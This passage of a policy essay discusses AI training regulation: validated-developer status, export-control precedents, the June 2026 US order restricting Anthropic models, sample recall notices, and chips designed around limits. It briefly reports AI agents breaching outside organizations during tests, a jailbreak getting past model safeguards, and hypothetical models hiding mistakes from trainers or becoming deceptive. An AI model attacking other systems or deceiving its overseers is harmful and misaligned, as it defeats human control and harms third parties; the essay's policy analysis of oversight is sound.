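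A presumption could also apply when a run stops for tests. The developer might get permission for the first tenth of the compute, after which officials would presume denial unless the partly trained model passed. If 10,000 chips sat idle during a 30-day wait, the developer would lose $18 million at an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour. The regulator could reduce this loss by agreeing on the tests and passing scores in advance, so that officials only had to check the results.

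## Validated end-users: approving the company instead of the transaction

An American company needs a license to sell advanced chips to China, but a government can also approve a buyer once and let suppliers ship to it without further applications. The United States has done this since 2007 through the Validated End-User (VEU) program, which approves selected foreign companies as trusted buyers. Any exporter with an order from a validated end-user can ship the approved items immediately, according to BIS. A training regulator could similarly approve a developer once and let it start certain runs without waiting for an official to judge each one.

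### What a company must show and accept

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which companies get validated end-user status. Under BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, as it stood in late 2024, the application lists the items the company wants to receive. The committee considers the company's record of legitimate use, its compliance with US export controls, its technology plans, its ties to other companies, and its ability to prevent misuse or diversion of computing resources. The company must agree to on-site reviews, and officials may visit before approving it.

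The general form of validated end-user status is available in China and India. BIS added another form for data centers elsewhere, except in countries under a US arms embargo. A validated end-user can receive only the items on its list, must use them at approved sites and can't pass them on without permission. In China it can use them only for civil purposes.

Before its first shipment arrives, the company must certify that it will follow the rules. After that, it must promptly report any important change in its circumstances and let officials inspect its records. Data centers also report twice a year on their equipment, how they use their computing power and what each customer does with it. An AI developer could report its training runs the same way, though half-yearly reports would often arrive too late, like the yearly encryption reports.

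A company that fails to get VEU status can still apply for individual licenses. Similarly, a new AI developer with no track record could still train a model if officials approved the particular run.

### How Samsung and SK Hynix lost their status

The United States began restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 but at first waived the restrictions for foreign-owned factories there. It gave Samsung a one-year exemption and extended it in October 2023, according to Global Trade Alert (2025). By 2025, the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, were both on the validated end-user (VEU) list.

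In late August 2025 BIS announced that it would remove them on December 31. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) gives no reason and does not say that either company broke its conditions. The Commerce Department called the authorizations a "Biden-era loophole", according to The Standard's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*. Outlook Business reported that the department said it would license equipment to keep the factories running but did not intend to let them expand or upgrade their technology. A company can therefore meet all its conditions and still lose its status because the government has reassessed the risk.

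BIS expected the removals to produce 1,000 more license applications a year. It estimated that filling in the forms would take 495 hours, or about half an hour per application, not including the officials' review.

The government then avoided much of this work by giving both companies annual licenses for 2026, as reported in Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which also lost its special status, said its own annual license let suppliers ship to its Nanjing factory without individual licenses, according to a report on SoylentNews. Such a license is close to Britain's open individual licence, except that it lasts one year and limits quantities. It ends unless the government renews it, whereas VEU status continued until the government removed it.

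Running a factory has been hard to distinguish from upgrading it. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* reports that Samsung is converting its factory in Xian from chips with about 200 layers of memory cells to a 286-layer design. Samsung says that this complies with US rules and adds no capacity. Reuters, which wrote the report, could not determine how much of the necessary equipment officials had licensed. SK Hynix wants to install equipment in an empty part of its Dalian factory and argues that this isn't an expansion because it built the space in 2023. AI developers permitted to "maintain" their existing models would have similar arguments, since they could describe almost any further training as maintenance. Limiting the FLOP used for that training would leave less room for dispute.

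The annual license has also become part of a larger negotiation. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm plans to invest about $45 billion in New York and says it needs the income from Dalian to pay for it. Its executives have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August 2026, according to The Standard's unnamed sources. By November the department had not approved the expansion, and the two sides were still negotiating the Dalian factory's license for 2027. Yearly renewals give a regulator regular leverage over a company, but they also let the company bargain each year with offers unrelated to safety.

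### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a far more ambitious system for AI chip exports that combined company status with country groups and quantity limits. It would have sorted countries into three tiers, according to Kharon, and capped chip sales to jurisdictions around the world, according to O'Melveny. The rule included a separate route for approved data center operators and a license exemption for small orders. It also included controls on the weights of certain AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

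Each part made up for a weakness in another. Country tiers are easy to apply, but they don't distinguish careful companies from careless ones in the same country. Approving individual companies does, but assessing every buyer takes a lot of work. The exception for small orders meant officials didn't have to assess the buyers who seemed least worth assessing, and the caps limited the harm if officials had misjudged a country.

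The small orders weren't very small by the standards of AI training. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The exception allowed more than 24 million TPP, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An H100 scores about 16,000, so a buyer could have received at least 1,500 of them without a license. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty, 1,500 H100s would complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about eight days. A hardware limit restricts how fast a company can train, but the company can still train a much larger model by training for longer. A pause would therefore also need to limit the total compute used in a run.

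The Diffusion Rule was never properly tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its staff not to enforce it. BIS cited industry concerns that the rule would suppress innovation, restrict access to foreign markets and harm US diplomacy. These objections were about the rule's expected effects, so its withdrawal shows that the system was politically fragile, not that it would have failed to control chips.

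The formal repeal took another 18 months. A new rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, companies could not be sure which parts were still valid, since some parts repeated earlier guidance. The new rule keeps the worldwide reach of an existing control on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it removes the worldwide licensing framework, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the data center VEU program among the parts BIS rescinded.

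The November rule uses company status more cautiously. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers with a US headquarters or parent if the supplier files monthly reports. It also requires a license when a data center anywhere abroad will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS cares most about this second control, and American data center operators get no exemption from it.

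### Judging the developer or the run

Trusted status for AI training would depend on a developer's security, its past compliance and its willingness to admit inspectors. Run criteria would depend on the size of the run, the training data, the method and the purpose of the model. The two address different parts of the risk. Let *p* be the chance that a run produces a dangerous model, *e* the chance that the developer then loses control of it or misuses it, and *H* the resulting harm. The expected harm is

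*p* × *e* × *H*

Good security and honest management reduce *e*, while limits on the run mainly reduce *p* and *H*. Suppose a trusted developer is one-fifth as likely as an ordinary one to lose control of a dangerous model, but a larger run is ten times as likely to produce such a model. The trusted developer's large run is then twice as risky as the ordinary developer's small one. These numbers are illustrative, but nobody can show that trust lowers the risk by more than extra compute raises it.

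An official who assesses a company once also gets fewer chances to notice a mistake. Suppose a developer's safety plans for ten training runs all contain the same flaw, and an official has a 50 percent chance of noticing it at each review. If the official reviews the company once, there is a 50 percent chance that all ten runs go ahead. If the official reviews each run separately and the reviews are independent, that chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Real reviews would not be fully independent, because an official who accepted an argument in March would probably accept it again in April.

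Trust in one company can also extend to others that nobody has checked. The United States gave approved chip packagers, which assemble and test finished chips, a fast track for work they handled for designers in third countries. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that the November rule cut it back sharply to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies. Even an honest packager could be unaware of who was behind an order. By analogy, a regulator that trusts a data center shouldn't assume it can trust every developer renting computers there.

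In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes overseeing both frontier AI developers and their individual training runs. Only developers that accept oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run. They would also notify the government before each such run and, as the risks grew, submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run, much as they approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield also proposes stricter security, audits of data centers and independent tests before release. Miotti and colleagues likewise propose licenses for large computing clusters and large runs.

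Belfield's proposal depends on there being few frontier developers, with visible sites. He expects only a handful of companies to carry out frontier runs, each perhaps once or twice a year, so the regulator could review every run as well as every company. A pause with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover smaller runs and many more developers. Trusted status would then be more attractive as a way to save officials' time, but the regulator would also know many of the developers less well.

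### What the 2026 incidents suggest

OpenAI and Anthropic would have been obvious candidates for trusted status at the start of 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier, according to OpenAI's incident report. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

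The companies disclosed these incidents, and a regulator would want that openness from a trusted developer. But a developer can report only what it has noticed. If an inspector had asked either company in June whether its models had broken into other organizations' systems, the company might have given a wrong answer in good faith. Record checks and half-yearly reports would have had the same weakness.

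The incidents also show that security has to cover more than theft. A data center with excellent locks and careful staff can still accidentally give an agent internet access. A more capable model may be better at finding such a connection, so *e* can rise along with *p*. A good security record with last year's models is therefore weaker evidence about next year's.

These incidents make it unwise to let a company exceed a training limit because of its reputation. They happened during tests of models, and they don't show that the training runs should have been illegal. They also don't make trusted status useless, since a company with poor security would probably have done worse.

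### Established companies and new ones

Critics usually object that trusted status favours companies that already have money and a track record. Suppose the security work and inspections for trusted status cost $2 million a year, while each individual application costs $300,000 in staff time and delay. Trusted status would then be cheaper for any company with at least seven runs a year. A large developer with 40 runs would pay $50,000 per run, while a start-up with two would find it cheaper to apply each time, at $300,000 per run. The start-up would also wait longer for every result.

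Belfield would reply that frontier training already costs too much for almost any new company, and that compliance would be a small fraction of the total cost. This is fairly convincing for the largest runs, but much less so under a pause, when most permitted runs would be small enough for universities and start-ups to afford.

A regulator could reduce the disadvantage to small developers without lowering its standards. A developer that completed three licensed runs without a serious breach could earn trusted status for similar runs. An approved data center could provide physical security for its tenants, who would have to prove only that their own staff and methods were sound. The regulator could also charge small developers less for inspections. Large companies would still have some advantage because they can employ more lawyers and security staff, but a start-up would have a realistic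 way to qualify.

Published criteria would also help companies see how to qualify. The VEU rules list what the committee considers, and the government publishes the names of approved companies. It is harder for an outsider to know how to qualify under a less formal approach, such as the exemption that, according to Mondaq, Commerce gave to "certain trusted partners" for one Anthropic model in June 2026.

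### Can a regulator afford to withdraw trust?

A regulator could come to depend on the companies it approves. Those companies would have the best information about frontier models and employ many of the people able to explain it. If three companies did most of the permitted medical and scientific training, suspending one would delay a lot of useful work. Officials might overlook a breach because they thought the delay would be worse.

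The regulator could get some of its information elsewhere, for instance from data center logs, independent laboratories and the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. It would still need technical staff who could interpret that information without the company's help. One benefit of having only a few large developers is that inspectors can visit each of them often.

The South Korean case suggests that a government can withdraw a valuable status if it has something less generous to replace it with. BIS removed the status from important factories, including the one in Xian that makes about 40 percent of Samsung's flash memory. But it gave four months' notice and then issued annual licenses, so production could continue. The decision would probably have been much harder if the only alternative had been to close the factories.

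Four months would be too long if a developer had lost control of an AI model. A training regulator would need the power to suspend status the same day, and it could use that power more readily if a suspended developer could still apply for individual licenses, as British exporters can. BIS can already revise, suspend or revoke VEU status in part, and a training regulator could similarly suspend one unsafe site without suspending the company's other sites.

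### A combined rule

Under the rule below, validated status would change how a company gets permission for a run, but the limit on a run would be the same for everyone. The rule uses the draft treaty's thresholds as an illustration.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Developer without status | Developer with status |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | May start without applying | May start without applying |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Applies for an individual license, with a presumption of approval | Notifies the regulator and starts, if the run meets published criteria |
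| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Applies for an individual license, with a presumption of denial | Applies under the same presumption, but officials use their existing file on its security |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Suppose an established laboratory with trusted status and a start-up without it each want to train a chemistry model with 6 × 10²² FLOP. The laboratory sends a notice describing its data, method, purpose and estimated compute, and starts training that day. The start-up sends the same information with evidence of its security, then waits perhaps 30 days for a license. If the data include instructions for making nerve agents, neither run meets the published criteria, and the laboratory must also apply for a license.

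The laboratory next proposes a general-purpose model of 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Officials don't need to inspect its site again, so they can start by reviewing the model, but they still presume denial. When the laboratory later asks to train a model of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they refuse regardless of its record.

Notified runs could still add up, so a yearly compute limit would be useful here too. If each trusted developer were allowed 3 × 10²³ FLOP of notified training a year, the laboratory could complete three runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP but would need a license for a fourth.

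If one of the laboratory's agents reaches an outside computer during a test, the laboratory reports it the same day and the regulator suspends its validated status. Any notified run stops at its next checkpoint until the laboratory gets a license to finish it. Officials also recheck any license that relied on the old security file. The laboratory can still apply for licenses, and if it had eight more notified runs planned that year, applying for all of them would cost about $2.4 million at the earlier figure. A regulator could impose so small a cost without much hesitation, but a company worth billions of dollars would hardly notice it, so serious negligence would need a separate fine.

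Status should last a year and end early if the developer changes hands, unless the regulator approves the new owner. BIS still listed the Dalian factory under Intel's name when it revoked the status in 2025, although SK Hynix had taken control before the 2022 restrictions. A new owner may keep the same buildings and staff but have different plans for the models, and the regulator granted the status partly on the basis of the previous owner's plans.

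## The June 2026 US order to Anthropic: moving a permitted activity into individual review

A regulator that lets developers train without applying for permission needs a quick way to stop a run that starts to look dangerous. US officials have a similar power over exports, and in June 2026 they used it on two finished Anthropic models. The order restricted who could access the models and did not restrict training, but it is still a useful example of a government moving one AI company's permitted activity into individual review within hours.

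### Catch-all controls and is-informed letters

Most export controls apply to items on a list. A catch-all control requires a license for an export that would not otherwise need one, because of what the buyer will do with the item (the end use) or who the buyer is (the end user). For example, a company might be able to sell an ordinary pump to a foreign brewery without a license but need one if it knows the pump is going to a chemical weapons plant.

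Catch-all controls usually depend on what the exporter knows, which gives an exporter some reason not to ask. The November 2026 chip rule addresses this by presuming that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data center won't provide information about its customers, as Katten notes. A training regulator could apply the same presumption to a data center that rents chips to a developer without asking what the developer is training.

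When officials know about a risk that the exporter doesn't, BIS can send an is-informed letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for a specified export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule normally requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, often before it issued a broader public rule.

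The company can still apply for a license, so the letter does not ban the activity outright. The sample authorization for weather models allows a similar notice.

### From free access to a license and back

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026 and limited access to it because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Fable 5, released to the public in June, was a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to block that use. The American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

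Within days, officials heard about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information came from a researcher at Amazon through its chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an individual license before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on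 top AI models*.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal note on Mondaq. The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans.

After talks, a second letter on June 26 removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. Fable 5 stayed unavailable, although it was the version with more safeguards. Officials could name everyone who would use Mythos 5, which they couldn't do for a public product.

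On June 30 the department lifted the requirement for both models, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. In his letter, Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

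Over 18 days, Mythos 5 went from needing no license to needing an individual one, then to something like a general authorization for listed users, and then back to needing no license. The three commitments don't include a test that another company could run on its own model to see whether it risked the same order.

### Is access an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to a Mayer Brown analysis on Mondaq. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a catch-all control on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

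The second ground fits the order badly. A control meant for particular countries and uses doesn't obviously justify a license requirement for every foreigner, including a Canadian who uses the model to write legal software. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented.

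Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* details a more basic objection. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if someone "releases" technology or source code. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access.

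One plausible reply from the government is that access can transfer some of a model's ability, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't count it as an export to give the finished program to a foreigner in the United States.

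The other reply is that the model's answers might themselves count as technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define the term to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. This supports controlling dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign access would also require evidence that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers.

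The objection to treating access as an export seems stronger than either reply, though no court has decided the question. BIS has since extended its regulation of remote access. WilmerHale describes the November rule as a significant exception to the bureau's earlier advice that the regulations did not cover providing computing power. But the rule covers the use of chips and does not settle whether using a model is an export. It also removed a listed control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so officials who wanted to restrict another model quickly might well send another letter.

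None of this would help much with a training run. A developer that trains a model in Texas with American staff and shows it to nobody abroad has exported nothing, even on the government's broad reading. A government that wanted to recall training runs would probably need a new law, which could also set the procedure in advance.

### Was the order disproportionate?

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if the same standard for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people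 were applied to everyone, it would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

The security case, as Rozenshtein relates it, comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides showed that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. The government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and used export control only after the company refused. If Sacks is right about the danger, even a day's delay could have been harmful, because anyone with an account could try the same method.

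The two accounts differ on whether the jailbroken Fable 5 could do anything dangerous that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 couldn't. An independent laboratory could have tested this by giving both models the same tasks. Without such a test, an outsider has to decide whether to believe a company with a product to sell or officials who didn't put their evidence in the letter.

The lack of reasons also made it hard to rule out favouritism. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. None of this shows that officials acted out of spite, but a written comparison with those models would have been a good answer to that suspicion.

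### A lawsuit without a ruling

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* might have tested the order in court. Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Fable 5, and its developers in Canada lost access. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute and other laws.

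The department lifted the order a week later, and Legion voluntarily dropped the case (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). The legal questions therefore remain open. Anthropic negotiated with the department rather than suing over the order.

An emergency order can easily end before a court rules on it, and the government can then issue another on the same disputed grounds. A developer whose training run had stopped would need a faster form of review.

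### A voluntary review with unpublished terms

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days, mainly so it can examine their cyber abilities. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

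Some critics think the order to Anthropic produced de facto licensing. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but a reasonable one, because officials who can issue an order without stating a standard may get a company to comply just by asking.

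The administration finished the framework for these reviews by its August 1 deadline. But the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

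Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew every test question could train its model to pass. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a compute or capability threshold, so developers know whether the review covers them. A training regulator could do this fairly easily because it would already have published compute thresholds.

### A sample recall notice for training

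A recall notice would order a developer to stop a lawfully started run while officials decided whether the run needed an individual license. The example below is for a chemistry model in training under a general authorization. The names, scores and periods are illustrative.

1. **Run.** This notice applies to Run 12 at the Northfield data center and to every copy of its model. It does not apply to the developer's other runs.
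2. **Trigger.** A general authorization does not cover a model that scores above 20 on the regulator's chemical weapons test. An independent laboratory reports that the latest checkpoint scored 31.
3. **Stopping.** The developer must stop at the next checkpoint, or within six hours if that is sooner. It must save the model, the training logs and everything necessary to resume the run.
4. **Access.** The developer must encrypt the saved model and give the regulator the key. Named technical staff may test it under supervision, whatever their nationality.
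5. **Time limit.** Within 14 days, the regulator must release the run or require an individual license for it. If it does neither, this notice lapses.
6. **Reasons.** The regulator will give the developer the test results today. The developer can get the run released by showing that the result was wrong, or by returning to an earlier checkpoint that scores 20 or less and removing the data responsible.
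7. **Review.** The developer may appeal to an independent panel, which must decide within five days. The regulator will publish a summary of the case within 30 days of its decision.

Several of these terms are responses to the June order. The fourth avoids a problem with that order, which also cut off access for Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak. The fifth replaces Lutnick's "until further notice". The sixth specifies how the developer can end the restriction, whereas Anthropic had to find this out through negotiation.

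The third term should make stopping fairly cheap. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour and saves a checkpoint every hour. Stopping immediately wastes at most $25,000 of computing, and waiting for the next checkpoint avoids that loss. Idle chips would cost $600,000 a day unless the developer can use them for something else, so leaving them idle for a full 14-day hold would cost $8.4 million.

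Whether to stop a run before investigating depends on how good the evidence is. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is correct, *h* the chance that a dangerous run causes irreversible harm on any given day, *H* the size of that harm and *k* the daily cost of stopping. Stopping first is worthwhile when

*p* × *h* × *H* > *k*

If *p* is 2 percent and *h* is 1 percent, the possible harm has to exceed $3 billion to justify idling those 10,000 chips. Harm on that scale is plausible for a frontier model that might escape its developer's control. For a run on 16 chips, which cost $960 a day, the threshold is $4.8 million.

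Stopping a training run also affects fewer outsiders than withdrawing a released product. No outside business relies on a half-trained model, so the developer bears most of the loss. A regulator could therefore reasonably stop a run on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a public product, if the possible harm were equally large and imminent.

### Speed, secrecy and the draft treaty's pause power

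Under the draft treaty, officials can pause a run or a class of runs if they see "worrisome" capabilities or behavior. This trigger is vaguer than a test score but covers dangers that nobody thought to test for. For instance, a model might start hiding its mistakes from the engineers training it, and a regulator that could act only on published scores would have to let the run continue.

A recall law could allow both kinds of trigger but set different time limits. A failed test could justify a 14-day hold. An unexpected behavior, or a credible tip like Amazon's, could justify three days, and the regulator would need test results or other technical evidence to extend the hold. The shorter limit would reduce the damage from a competitor's false tip. Evidence might also come from the external auditors that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire by the end of 2026,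 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The power to pause a class is useful when the problem lies in a shared method. If one laboratory found that a training technique reliably made models deceptive, stopping only that laboratory would leave its competitors free to use the same technique. But a class notice also makes a false alarm more expensive. Stopping 50 runs of the size above for two weeks would cost $420 million. Officials could start by holding the run that produced the evidence and asking the other developers to test their latest checkpoints, then extend the hold to any runs whose checkpoints showed the same behavior.

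Secrecy is easier to justify before a fix exists, because attackers can use a public description of a jailbreak. An order that affects a popular product is hard to keep secret, though, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter within four days. No customers would notice a stopped training run, so the order could stay secret much longer, and a mistake or an abuse of the power could go on longer as well. The sample notice therefore requires publication afterwards. The summary could leave out dangerous technical details but should state what triggered the hold, how long it lasted and what the result was, so that other developers can avoid the same problem.

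The automatic lapse in the fifth term favours predictability over safety. That is acceptable for a small chemistry model but risky for a run near the frontier. After 14 days, a hold on a frontier run should instead go to a named senior official for a signed decision, as with overdue license applications.

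## Chips and training runs designed to stay under a limit

A recall notice can stop a run that breaks the terms of its authorization, but some developers would obey the terms and still defeat the purpose of a pause. They could design a run to finish just below a limit, or split a large project into parts that each stay below it. Chip makers and bank customers have avoided other limits in these ways, and the government's responses are a useful guide to what might work for AI training.

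### The A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing their use in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its computing performance had to be at least 4,800 on the TPP scale, which the AI Diffusion Rule later used. Its interconnect, the link through which it exchanges data with other chips, had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022).

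The interconnect limit made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips have to keep exchanging results, and a slow link leaves them idle.

Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within about a month, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast but exchanged data more slowly. The H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100, followed in 2023.

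| Chip | Computing performance | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Covered by the 2022 rule | Covered by the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |

The slower link was a handicap, but engineers could work around it. DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-V3 on roughly 2,000 H800s, in a run about three times the draft treaty's limit. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS had already concluded that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI".

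The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could stay outside the rule by giving up some interconnect speed while keeping all of the computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this test with one that covered any chip with a performance of at least 4,800, however slow its interconnect.

The 2023 rule also added a measure called performance density, roughly a chip's performance divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a density of at least 5.92 faces the strictest controls once its performance reaches 1,600. This makes it harder to get around the rule by selling more, smaller chips. Suppose a chip has an area of 800 square millimetres and a performance of 4,800, so its density is 6. If the manufacturer divides the design into three, each smaller chip has a performance of 1,600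 and a density of 6, so the rule still covers it. Dividing the design into four would bring each chip's performance down to 1,200, below the 1,600 threshold, but the buyer would then have to link four times as many chips.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the controls started for a chip of its density. The government closed this gap too in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China.

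The first correction took almost 13 months to come into force, and the second took another 17. A training regulator would need to act faster, because at the speed assumed in the draft treaty, 1,000 H100s could complete more than 30 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 months.

Giving developers long notice of a lower limit would also be risky, because they could rush to start large runs before it applied. Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that delayed rules are easier to understand and obey, but BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. BIS put the 2022 rule into force at once, asked for comments, and used the 43 relevant responses when it revised the chip controls. A training regulator could do the same for large runs and give notice only for small ones.

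### Lawful design and breach

Nvidia broke no rule by making the A800, which it designed to stay below a published limit. Wind River, by contrast, made sales that the regulations prohibited. If the government fined companies for complying with its rules, they could not rely on any published limit, so the proper response was to change the rules for future sales.

Regulators often want companies to design to a limit. If a ban leads a laboratory to cut a training run from 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 9 × 10²³ FLOP, the ban has worked. It has worked less well if the laboratory also finds a more efficient method and gets the same model anyway. Better algorithms can weaken the effect of a limit on training, as the A800's design weakened the effect of limits on chips.

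*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using broad capability tests to adjust the threshold. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP matches the scores of an older one that took 3 × 10²⁴. The same ability now takes 30 percent of the compute, so the regulator would lower the limit to 3 × 10²³. The paper acknowledges that such tests are imprecise and suggests leaving a large safety margin. The regulator also learns about the improvement only after someone has trained the more efficient model.

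A developer who splits a project does the same training but reports it in more pieces. Splitting differs from both kinds of design because it doesn't make the project smaller or more efficient. Whether it is a breach depends on whether the rule adds the pieces together.

### Two rules against splitting

License Exception LVS lets American exporters send low-value orders to many countries without a license. Each type of product has its own dollar limit. If the limit for a valve is $5,000 and a foreign factory wants $12,000 worth, the Bureau of Industry and Security rule doesn't let the exporter split the purchase into three orders or three shipments to make it look eligible. An order that was within the limit from the start can go in several shipments, for example if some of the valves are out of stock.

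The exception also caps yearly exports of one type of product to one recipient at 12 times the limit, or $60,000 for the valves. The cap applies even if every order is genuine and the goods travel through several intermediaries. An inspector can check compliance from invoices without knowing why anyone placed an order.

Another clause forbids buyers and sellers to "structure or adjust" orders to meet the limit. It clearly applies if the factory orders $5,000 of valves now and secretly plans to order the rest later. It arguably also applies if the factory decides to make do with $5,000 worth, because that too is adjusting an order. A training rule with the same wording might punish a laboratory for shrinking its model to stay under the limit.

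US banking law has a similar pair of rules. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. *Aggregation*, a Treasury regulation in the eCFR, requires a bank to add up one person's cash deposits during a business day, across all its branches, if it knows about them. A bank that knows a customer made two $7,500 cash deposits on Monday must therefore report them, whatever the customer intended.

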